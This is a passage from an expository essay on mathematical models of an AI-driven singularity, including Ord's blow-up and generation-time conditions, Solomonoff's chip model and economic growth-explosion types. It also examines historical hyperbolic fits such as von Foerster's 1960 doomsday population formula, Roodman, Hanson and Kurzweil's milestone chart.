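Here A is some measure of an AI system's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets how much progress speeds up as A rises, so that doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r. The system must then gain twice as much to double again, so the next doubling takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1 − r), times as long as the last one. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

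| r | Kind of growth | Second doubling takes | Reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2 years | never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.41 years | never |
| 1 | Exponential | 1 year | never |
| 1.01 | Hyperbolic | 0.993 years | 145 years |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 0.93 years | 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 0.71 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 0.5 years | 2 years |

When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity. His paper *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) shows that the date of the singularity moves further away as the exponent approaches 1, but disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

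AI could produce an exponent above 1 even if new ideas become harder to find, as most economists think they do. Ord explains how, using a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate each other's work. A number λ of at most 1 represents this effect, and a number β represents how much harder each new idea is to find than the last. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, and A measures how much work they get out of a given amount of computing power, every improvement in A also increases the number of researchers. The exponent then becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7, for example, a β of 0.5 gives an exponent of 1.2 and the model reaches infinity, while a β of 0.9 gives 0.8 and it doesn't.

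Some researchers use r for the ratio λ/β rather than for the exponent. The ratio and the exponent have different values, but both are above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

Ord cautions that this is not really a model of an intelligence explosion, because it describes more and more AI workers, or faster ones, none of which needs to be cleverer than the first. In Vinge's terms, they might all be weakly superhuman.

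### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

In this equation, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. To see why, we can replace kA^r with any rule f(A) that gives the speed of progress at each level of capability. Climbing a small step dA at speed f(A) takes a time of dA/f(A). The time to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

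t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

The curve has a singularity if this sum is finite and f(A) stays positive however large A becomes. Ord calls the first requirement the *blow-up condition*.

If A starts at 1 and grows at the rate f(A) = A², the time to reach level A is 1 − 1/A, which never exceeds 1, so the curve reaches infinity at t = 1. If f(A) = A, the time is log A (the natural logarithm), which has no upper limit. If f(A) = A log A, the time grows like log(log A), which increases very slowly but also has no upper limit. In this last case, A grows double exponentially, so it overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity.

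The next table compares several rules, with times in years. It uses 1 + log A instead of log A, as Moravec does, so that every quantity can start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate.

| dA/dt | Time to a million | Time to 10^100 | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| √A | 1,998 | 2 × 10^50 | never |
| A | 13.8 | 230 | never |
| A(1 + log A) | 2.7 | 5.4 | never |
| A^1.1 | 7.5 | just under 10 | 10 |
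| A(1 + log A)² | 0.93 | 0.996 | 1 |
| A² | 0.999999 | just under 1 | 1 |

A^1.1 reaches infinity in ten years and the double exponential in the third row never does, but the double exponential reaches a million almost five years sooner. It stays ahead until a tiny fraction of a second before year 10, when both quantities are far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a curve with a singularity may take longer to reach any size that could matter than a curve without one.

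Kurzweil prefers the double exponential. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, he argued that the internet's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value grows as n log n. He thought it hard to justify an exponent above 1. According to Ord, he also found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Ord had arrived at a similar argument before he found Kurzweil's. If each AI researcher's productivity rises only with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, A, progress will follow A log A.

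But very few rules produce super-exponential growth without a singularity. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm in Kurzweil's rule produces a singularity, and Ord shows that raising it to any power above 1 does too. If research is slightly less productive than Kurzweil's rule requires, growth may not be super-exponential at all.

Sandberg has a more specific objection to Kurzweil's model, in which the resources available for computing grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of how much knowledge grows. He points out that greater knowledge would presumably enrich the economy that supplies those resources, in which case the model would reach infinity after all. Kurzweil's own law of accelerating returns includes a similar feedback, since he says that people devote more resources to a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil's doubt about infinite knowledge is a good reason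 to expect real growth to fall short of infinity, but it doesn't justify leaving the feedback out of the equation.

### Progress in rounds

All these equations assume that an improvement speeds up research the moment it appears. In practice, a company has to train a new model before the model can help build the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own sound from a loudspeaker thirty metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel that distance. A smooth curve describes steps this short well, but a round of AI development can last months or years.

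If growth happens in rounds of fixed length, it can't reach infinity in a finite time, however extreme the rule. Under the rule f(A) = A², a system that starts at 1 reaches infinity after one year if growth is continuous. If the gain arrives only at the end of each year, the system adds 1² and gets to 2, then adds 2² and gets to 6. The following values are 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is still faster than any exponential, but the value is finite in every year because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

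To reach infinity, the system must complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time* and proves that progress in rounds has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains do not, so that capability eventually passes every level.

He names the first condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who argued that a runner must cover an infinite series of ever shorter distances to finish a race.

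Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose round n takes 1/n years, so the rounds last one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit. A million rounds take 14.4 years and a billion take 21.3. Capability A can't reach infinity in a finite time on this schedule, even if every round multiplies it by 2^A. But if round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, all the rounds together take about 101 years. Then even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough for a singularity, because their total also has no limit.

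On the second condition, Walsh observes that a machine could improve itself infinitely often and still stay below a fixed limit. If it starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, it will never pass 200, however short the rounds become. He is right about this series, but diminishing gains are not enough by themselves to prevent a singularity. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on also diminish, yet their total grows without limit. A critic who relies on diminishing returns has to show that the gains shrink quickly enough to keep the total finite.

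### A singularity in four years

Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of designing faster chips, and that the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

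2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

The generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, so computers become infinitely fast after four years.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more complicated model, in which people buy AI researchers to work alongside human ones. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every four years if humans worked alone, and that this doubling time would shrink as the research community grew. How soon the model reaches infinity depends on how much people spend. If they spend enough each year to buy, at the initial prices, the equivalent of the whole human computer science community, it takes 4.6 years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount.

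Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations stop being valid before that point. The doubtful assumption in his model was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had so far required a series of entirely new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He thought it very likely, though, that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold during the 11.1 years.

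The simplified model fails sooner if rounds can't become arbitrarily short. Suppose making and installing a new generation of chips takes some minimum time, however fast the designers think. The doublings then follow the schedule above until they reach this minimum, and every later doubling takes the same time.

| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
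| No minimum | infinite | no value |
| One day | 2,048 times | 2^376 times |
| One month | 64 times | 262,144 times |
| Six months | 16 times | 64 times |
| Two years | 4 times | 4 times |

Any minimum doubling time removes the singularity, because growth speeds up for a while and then settles into an exponential. With a minimum of one month, this exponential is still extremely fast, but nothing special happens in year 4. With a minimum of one day, other limits would surely stop the growth during the fifth year, since 376 doublings would multiply the starting amount by 2^376, a number with 114 digits.

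Ord thinks that some such minimum is very likely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and developing a better method of training a model could take months. Some loops are much quicker, such as an AI agent rewriting its own *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions, which can take seconds. If quick loops could drive the whole process, the minimum would hardly matter, but Ord expects them to stop producing improvements soon unless the model also changes. This seems reasonable, but it is an engineering judgement that does not follow from his theorem.

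Ord describes an intelligence explosion with several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, rounds of research get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the machines approach some ceiling. The most dangerous part might not have an unusual shape. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress along the same curve as before.

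### Rising growth rates are not enough

A measure's growth rate can keep rising without the measure ever becoming infinite. Suppose that an important measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, growth in month n is 10n%. After a year the measure has grown about 310-fold, and after ten years it is growing by 1,200% a month. Ord gives the corresponding smooth curve as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. A forecaster who knows only the equation dA/dt = kA^r may conclude from the first three months that the growth must be hyperbolic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar inference when it links high returns to AI research with hyperbolic growth.

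These figures don't even fit a hyperbola. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the quantity becomes infinite. If the rate doubles from 10% to 20% within a month, half of the remaining time has passed and one month is left, so the next figure should be infinite, not 30%.

A more general test is to plot one divided by the growth rate. For a hyperbola, this value falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t\*. For the example above, the value goes from 10 to 5 to 3.3 and flattens out. Real measurements are much noisier, and a process might follow a straight line for a time, then depart from it when rounds stop getting shorter. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can prove that a singularity is coming or rule one out, because the blow-up condition concerns the whole path to infinity. Evidence of high returns is still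 a reason to think an explosion more likely. He suggests watching the generation time as well, and recommends that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report it.

The generation time is easy to confuse with the doubling time. In the earlier example, where capability grew from 1,806 to 3,263,442 in one yearly round, the doubling time shrinks towards zero although every round takes a year. This is a sign of super-exponential growth, but a singularity is possible only if the generation time also shrinks towards zero.

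### The choice of measure

The shape of a curve also depends on what A measures. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 Elo rating points makes a player ten times as likely to win as to lose, ignoring draws. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about a third every year. Ord says it is unclear which is the better description of progress in chess. Anyone who says that AI is improving exponentially should therefore specify the scale.

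A singularity is more robust than an exponential in this respect. If a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm goes to infinity at the same date, so switching from odds to Elo points would not remove the singularity. The climb does look far less dramatic on the logarithmic scale, since when 1/(1 − t) reaches a million, its natural logarithm is only 13.8.

Other changes of scale do remove the infinity. Suppose an AI system does 90% of its tasks correctly, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month.

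| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows an exact hyperbola with a singularity in month 10. In that month, the system merely stops making mistakes on these tasks. Few systems are ever perfect, but perfection on a limited set of tasks is physically possible.

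Ord borrows the distinction physicists make between *coordinate* and *essential* singularities. The equations in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the coordinates he had used, which makes it a coordinate singularity. The singularity at the centre is essential, because no change of coordinates removes it. (This use of "essential" differs from the mathematical one that Ulam may have had in mind.) The infinity in the table is a coordinate singularity, since it disappears when we measure reliability as a percentage.

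METR's measure of the longest software task an AI system can complete is somewhat like the last column. Ord argues that even an infinite score would show only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested. The system might still be worse than people at learning on the job or having original ideas.

This is a problem for Kendiukhov's strong singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity. He chose this definition to avoid disputes over thresholds, and wrote that if a strong singularity occurs, every other kind of singularity has occurred too. That doesn't hold for every measure of intelligence. The number of tasks completed per failure can go to infinity while machines remain below the human level in other respects. Ord suspects that the efficiency of AI software could also go to infinity while machines fall short elsewhere, since unlimited computing might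 not help much with work whose quality nobody can check automatically. So people would still have to agree on a measure of intelligence, even if they didn't have to agree on a threshold.

### Two kinds of growth explosion

Economists have a simpler classification for the growth of output. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call growth a *Type I* explosion if its rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment, and a *Type II* explosion if output becomes infinite at a finite date. Double exponential growth and the 10%, 20%, 30% sequence are Type I, while hyperbolic growth is Type II.

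In their model, a Type I explosion happens if machines take over all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate. Machines can then build more machines even if the number of people doesn't grow. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year and reinvestment initially adds another 3%, for total growth of 5%. The part that comes from reinvestment is proportional to the level of technology, so it doubles about every 35 years. Annual growth would be 8% after 35 years, 14% after 70 and nearly 100% after 175.

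A Type II explosion happens if machines also take over the production of ideas and each idea makes later ones easier to find. The equation is then essentially Ord's with an exponent above 1. Complete automation isn't always necessary. In one example, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and output still becomes infinite if technology raises output strongly enough. Charles Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credited Phil Trammell with a correct one. The example assumes that cheap machine work can substitute for scarce human work. If every task is essential and nothing can replace it, the tasks that only people can do will hold back growth.

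Aghion and colleagues consider this the main objection to economic singularities, and it would apply even to a superintelligence. Suppose a new medicine needs one year of research and nine years of trials. An infinitely intelligent researcher who could not shorten the trials would save only one of the ten years. The chapter contrasts computers, which have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, with power stations, whose efficiency has improved modestly because thermodynamics limits it. Economic growth has not sped up along with computing. So machine intelligence could explode while the economy grew at a fairly ordinary rate.

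They also doubt that ideas will keep coming. They write that an AI system might be a much better fisherman than any human researcher, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

In a footnote, they read Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil as predicting a Type I. They seem right about Kurzweil, whose projected growth rates rise but stay finite. Their reading of Vinge is doubtful, because his 1993 paper contains no quantitative model, as Sandberg points out, and he later said that nothing need become infinite.

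### What an infinity in a model means

Some economists reject any growth model that reaches infinity. Sandberg quotes two papers whose equations or criteria exclude this outcome. He objects that a model need not hold for all time to be useful. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two points at zero distance, but physicists still use it for planets, which would collide long before their centres met. Sandberg would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, not by its behaviour near the infinity.

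The infinity then means that the model will fail before t\*, because something it leaves out will become important. How early it fails depends on what that is. Suppose a hyperbola reaches infinity in ten years, but the real quantity has a ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the hyperbola reaches it about five minutes before t\*. If the ceiling is only a hundred times the starting level, it does so about five weeks before. A forecaster who was wrong about the ceiling by a factor of ten thousand could still be right about the date to within a few weeks. Ord defends such models on the related ground that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still describe an enormous range of capability.

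But this works only if the model fails because of a ceiling. If it fails because rounds can't get any shorter, the date may mean nothing. In Solomonoff's example with a minimum round of six months, growth becomes an ordinary exponential after three years, and computers keep doubling in speed at the same rate long after year 4.

### Which breaks the curves allow

A discontinuity can be a jump in level, a jump in growth rate or a change in kind. The curves differ in which of these they can contain.

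| Curve | Date it singles out | Discontinuity it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | None | A change in kind, at a threshold that people must find by other means |
| Double exponential | None | The same |
| Hyperbola | t\*, when it reaches infinity | Some change before t\*, of a kind the curve does not specify |
| Super-exponential growth in rounds | The end of every round | Jumps in level, which become larger each time |
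| Exponential that gives way to a faster one | The changeover | A jump in growth rate, if the changeover is quick |
| S-shaped curve | The inflexion point | None, because growth turns smoothly from speeding up to slowing down |

Kurzweil's smooth curves belong in the first two rows, so the rupture he expects has to be a change in kind, such as the point at which machines can do everything that people can. Such changes are common. If a river rises by two centimetres an hour, the town floods when the water reaches the top of the bank, and the rate of rise alone isn't enough to predict when that will happen.

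A growth curve can jump sharply without going to infinity. In the example of yearly rounds, one system scores 42 and its successor scores 1,806. People who used only the released systems would experience a sudden break, even though the same rule produced each system from the last.

A lasting jump in growth rate is the easiest kind to look for in data. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* treats it as separate from both types of explosion. Their example is the Industrial Revolution, which raised the world's growth rate from nearly zero to a little over 2% a year. Ord's explosion would end in such a jump if it reached the fast exponential phase, but the changeover could take years, in which case nobody could date it to a particular day.

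## Does history show growth heading for a singularity?

The best-known attempt to find a growth singularity in historical data is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", an article about human population that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* in November 1960. They calculated that if the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on that day. That day has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion.

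### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. They put the margin of error on the date at five and a half years. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe in the infinity and wanted to draw attention to population growth.

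Most animals breed more slowly as they become crowded, because they compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming shortages. The three authors therefore assumed in their formula that the percentage growth rate rises with the number of people, which produces a hyperbola.

The table compares the formula with the actual population at the start of each year.

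| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |
| One day before infinity | 62 trillion | 8.3 billion |

With 62 trillion people, each would have had between two and three square metres of land.

Demographers and mathematicians wrote to *Science* to call the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). But for three decades its formula looked better than they had expected. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the table shows that he was right, since the formula did not overtake the real population until about 1993.

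By then growth had been slower than the curve's rate for years. The curve's yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The real rate peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), and had fallen to about 1% by 2020. It dropped below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, but population was already so far above the curve that it stayed there for almost twenty more years.

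This partly explains why researchers disagree about when the hyperbola ended. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) puts the turn at around 1950, *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) at 1960, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) at the late 1970s. Yakovenko puts it after 2000. They use different curves, and some look at the growth rate while others look at population size. If experts with complete records can differ by fifty years about when a trend ended, people living through such a change may not notice it.

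Growth left the curve because people started having fewer children. Death rates had fallen first, especially among the young, which is why growth was so fast in the 1960s. Birth rates then fell too, as parents came to expect their children to survive, more girls went to school, and contraception spread. Demographers call this sequence the *demographic transition*. Today's birth rate is slightly less than half that of 1960, according to SciTechDaily. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended a cut of about this size. They imagined a "peoplo-stat" that would regulate births much as a thermostat regulates heat, but most countries reached the lower rate without one.

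According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall argues in a recent *Science* article that the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law. He finds no error in the mathematics. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) gives a more technical reason to distrust the formula near its singularity. It derives the hyperbola from a more general growth equation by omitting terms that are negligible only while the population is small. But those terms would make growth even faster, so they cannot explain why real growth slowed.

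### Henry Adams's phases

Henry Adams's deadline of 2025 had passed a year earlier. Fisher and Severini trace it to his law of acceleration. In 1909 Adams proposed that the length of each phase of human thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous phase. He derived his dates from this rule, not by fitting a curve to data. If a mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, an electric phase would last about 17 years and an "ethereal" phase about four, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

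This rule gives different results in different units of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. A law of history should not depend on the choice of unit, and a hyperbola at least avoids this problem.

### How far back does the hyperbola go?

Von Foerster's formula also implies that the world's population was one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The more serious problem is within recorded history, where Yakovenko finds that the curve holds for only about three centuries.

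He checks whether 1/N falls in a straight line. If N follows a hyperbola, it does, and it reaches zero at the date of the singularity. Estimates of world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 do not lie on a single line. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE and then gradually sped up. Around 1700 it changed sharply, and 1/N began to fall about four times as fast. From then until 2000 the points follow a straight line that would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend upwards, away from zero.

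Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also arrives at about 1700, using a very different model in which intelligent life must first pass through six unlikely steps. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* instead finds hyperbolic growth over two million years, with only three interruptions, and treats the apparent modern take-off as an illusion that any hyperbola creates.

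Yakovenko's fit to the population data before 1700 also has a singularity, but in the year 3130. If he is right, a scholar who fitted the best curve in 1690 would have been badly misled. This is hard to reconcile with Scott Alexander's claim in the Slate Star Codex post *1960* that economic progress throughout history pointed to the early 21st century, give or take a century or two. Alexander was describing the doubling time of the economy, not population, but for most of history the two grew at nearly the same rate.

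Yakovenko also replaces the infinity with a peak, predicting that population will reach a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and then fall. That peak already looks too low, because the population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and has been growing by about 70 million a year, enough to pass 8.23 billion by 2026. The United Nations expects growth to continue into the 2080s. Knowing that hyperbolic growth must end therefore didn't help much in predicting what would come next.

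### Why more people might mean faster growth

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave hyperbolic growth a clearer explanation, using population estimates from one million BC to 1990. His argument combines two assumptions:

- Anyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so a larger population produces more useful ideas.
- For most of history, better technology led to more people, not richer ones, because population grew until it had used up the extra food.

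Suppose each idea raises the food supply by a fixed percentage. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas a year, so the food supply, and with it the population, grows at twice the percentage rate. The growth rate is therefore proportional to the population, which gives a hyperbola with the same shape as von Foerster's.

Kremer found that the estimates supported this prediction for most of history. He also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed better technology. By about 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This fits the theory well, but five regions are a small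 sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could farm.

Kremer assumed that people have fewer children once they become rich enough, so his theory allows population to stop following the hyperbola. It therefore explains both the long acceleration and its end, which von Foerster's formula cannot.

The same pattern appears in economic output. Using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy. In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted singular curves to both population and output, and concluded that both pointed to a change of regime in 2052, give or take ten years. They thought the transition had already begun, because population growth had peaked around 1970.

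Yakovenko shows that Johansen and Sornette's population data constrained the date of a singularity only loosely. They tried three dates and fitted the exponent to each. The exponents were 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050, and all three gave reasonable fits to the data up to 2000. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a Lithuanian physics blog, shows that even 2100 fits fairly well with an exponent of 1.17.

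### Growth with luck in it

All these curves leave out chance, although plagues, wars and lucky inventions have pushed growth up and down. In 2020 David Roodman, an economist at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model that includes it. As in the earlier models, the growth rate tends to rise with the size of the economy, but random shocks also raise or lower it, so each run produces a different possible history and future. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and got a range of dates for when output would become infinite, with the middle of the range in the 2040s.

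Using output instead of population avoids the most obvious failure of von Foerster's forecast. Roodman explains in an essay for Open Philanthropy that for most of history a larger economy meant more people at about the same standard of living. In the last century or so, most of the world has had fewer children and become richer, and total output has kept rising.

Roodman did not take the infinity literally either. Including randomness shows the forecast's uncertainty but does not necessarily make the forecast more accurate, because the range of outcomes reflects only the kinds of shock in the model. It would not account for a permanent change in how growth works, such as the fall in birth rates.

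More data may not narrow the spread much. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a model in which improvements arrive at random moments and each one makes the next likely to come sooner. They prove that the uncertainty about the time left shrinks only in proportion to that time. If a forecaster's typical error is four years when the expected wait is ten years, it will still be nearly five months when the expected wait is one year. No historian knows the model's parameters exactly, but the result would hold even for a forecaster who did.

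### A smooth curve or a series of jumps

Robin Hanson described the same history differently in 2000, showing that a few successive exponentials fit two million years of world output well. The hunter-gatherer economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farming economy roughly every 1,000, and the industrial economy has doubled about every 15. The growth rate was steady within each era and rose from one era to the next.

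Growth stays finite in Hanson's eras, but the pattern suggests that the rate could suddenly change again. Hanson tentatively concluded that a new era might begin within a century and have a doubling time of weeks or less. But there have been only two such changes since the first hunters, which is too few for anyone to estimate the timing or size of a third with much confidence.

The two descriptions differ most clearly over the long farming era. Von Foerster's curve implies that the yearly growth rate rose from about 0.05% in the year 1 to 0.19% in 1500, multiplying the population by 3.8. Hanson's account implies that it stayed near 0.07%, multiplying the economy by about 2.8. Historians' estimates of the population range from about 170 million to 400 million for the year 1 and from about 425 million to 540 million for 1500, so the population could have multiplied by anywhere from 1.06 to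 3.2.

The main criticism that Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) was that the figures for ancient times are too poor to show whether growth followed a hyperbola or a series of separate accelerations. Many of them are little better than guesses, so a statistical test that treats them as measurements can give a falsely precise answer. If a scholar filled gaps in the record by assuming smooth growth, the test may detect that assumption rather than a real historical pattern.

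In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused on too narrow a claim. In Kremer's theory, the growth rate is proportional to population, so doubling the population doubles the rate. But a singularity requires only that the growth rate rise as some positive power of size. Roodman estimated this power at about 0.55 for world output, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half.

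He is right about what a singularity requires, but the power greatly affects the date. If an economy now growing at 3% a year followed Kremer's rule exactly, it would become infinite in 33 years. With a power of 0.55, it would take 61 years. The reply also doesn't answer Garfinkel's main objection, that poor data make it hard to know whether one rule held throughout history, whatever its power. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a writer who uses the accelerating pattern in his own arguments calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous and says he is far from confident.

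The choice between the fits determines what kind of discontinuity history supports.

| Fit | Breaks in the past | What it suggests about the future |
|---|---|---|
| One hyperbola (von Foerster, Kremer's theory before incomes rise) | None | Some change before a fixed date |
| Accelerating growth with random shocks (Roodman) | None, apart from good and bad luck | Some change before a date that could fall anywhere in a wide range |
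| Separate curves before and after 1700 (Yakovenko) | A jump in growth rate around 1700 | A peak and then decline |
| Exponential eras (Hanson) | Jumps in growth rate when farming and industry began | Possibly another jump, at no particular date |

Only Hanson's and Yakovenko's fits include a break that has already happened. If growth has followed a single hyperbola, the Industrial Revolution was a steep part of that curve, which makes it a poor precedent for a sudden break.

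### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil's best-known historical chart plots important events, from the first life on Earth to the personal computer, rather than population or output. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that evolution and technology have been accelerating together for billions of years.

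Kurzweil used fifteen lists by different people and organisations to answer the charge that he had picked events to suit his theory. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected most of them. Modis grouped events with close dates, averaged the dates, and called the results *canonical milestones*. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list of turning points. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term social change, later fitted hyperbolas to both lists. The curve for the Modis–Kurzweil list has its singularity in 2029, and the curve for Panov's has its singularity in 2027.

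Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, print both lists. These are some of the 27 entries on the Modis–Kurzweil list:

| Milestone | Age in years |
|---|---|
| Milky Way and first stars | 10 billion |
| Life on Earth | 4 billion |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 430 million |
| Human and chimpanzee lines divide | 5.1 million |
| Rock art | 35,800 |
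| Agriculture | 11,000 |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 |
| Renaissance and scientific method | 539 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars and aircraft | 100 |
| Internet and human genome | 5 |

The straight line shows that each milestone is, on average, about 2.3 times as old as the next. There are good reasons to expect this pattern from almost any list of this kind. Twenty-seven events spaced evenly over ten billion years would be about 370 million years apart, and would probably leave out all of human history. A list that includes both the first stars and the internet has to place events more and more densely towards the present.

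Recent events are also better documented. Fossils and tools preserve little of what happened a million years ago, while written records cover the last two centuries in great detail. The list's subject also narrows, from the galaxy to life on one planet, then to mammals, apes, people and finally a few industrial countries. A list that followed the ancestors of beetles would have far fewer entries for the last ten thousand years.

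Whoever makes the list must also decide what counts as one event. The Modis–Kurzweil list treats radio, electricity, cars and aircraft as part of a single milestone, but has separate entries for the control of fire and fire-starting techniques. Splitting the inventions around 1900 into four milestones would shrink the gaps there. Using several lists protects against one person's preferences, but not against habits that all the list-makers share. Korotayev's two dates also give each other little independent support, because both lists include the Cambrian explosion, agriculture, writing, the fall of Rome and the Industrial Revolution.

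Logarithmic axes also hide large errors. The Modis–Kurzweil list dates the extinction of the dinosaurs to 54.6 million years ago, while Panov's gives the correct date, 66 million years ago. An error of eleven million years hardly moves the point, because the chart covers more than nine powers of ten.

The chart's biggest weakness for dating the Singularity is that its horizontal axis counts back from the present. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so neither the present nor the future can appear on it. If we moved the "present" from 2000 to 1800 and left out the later events, agriculture would be 10,800 years old instead of 11,000. Most of the other points would move even less, and the line would look about as straight as before. Almost all the information about the date must therefore come from the last few events.

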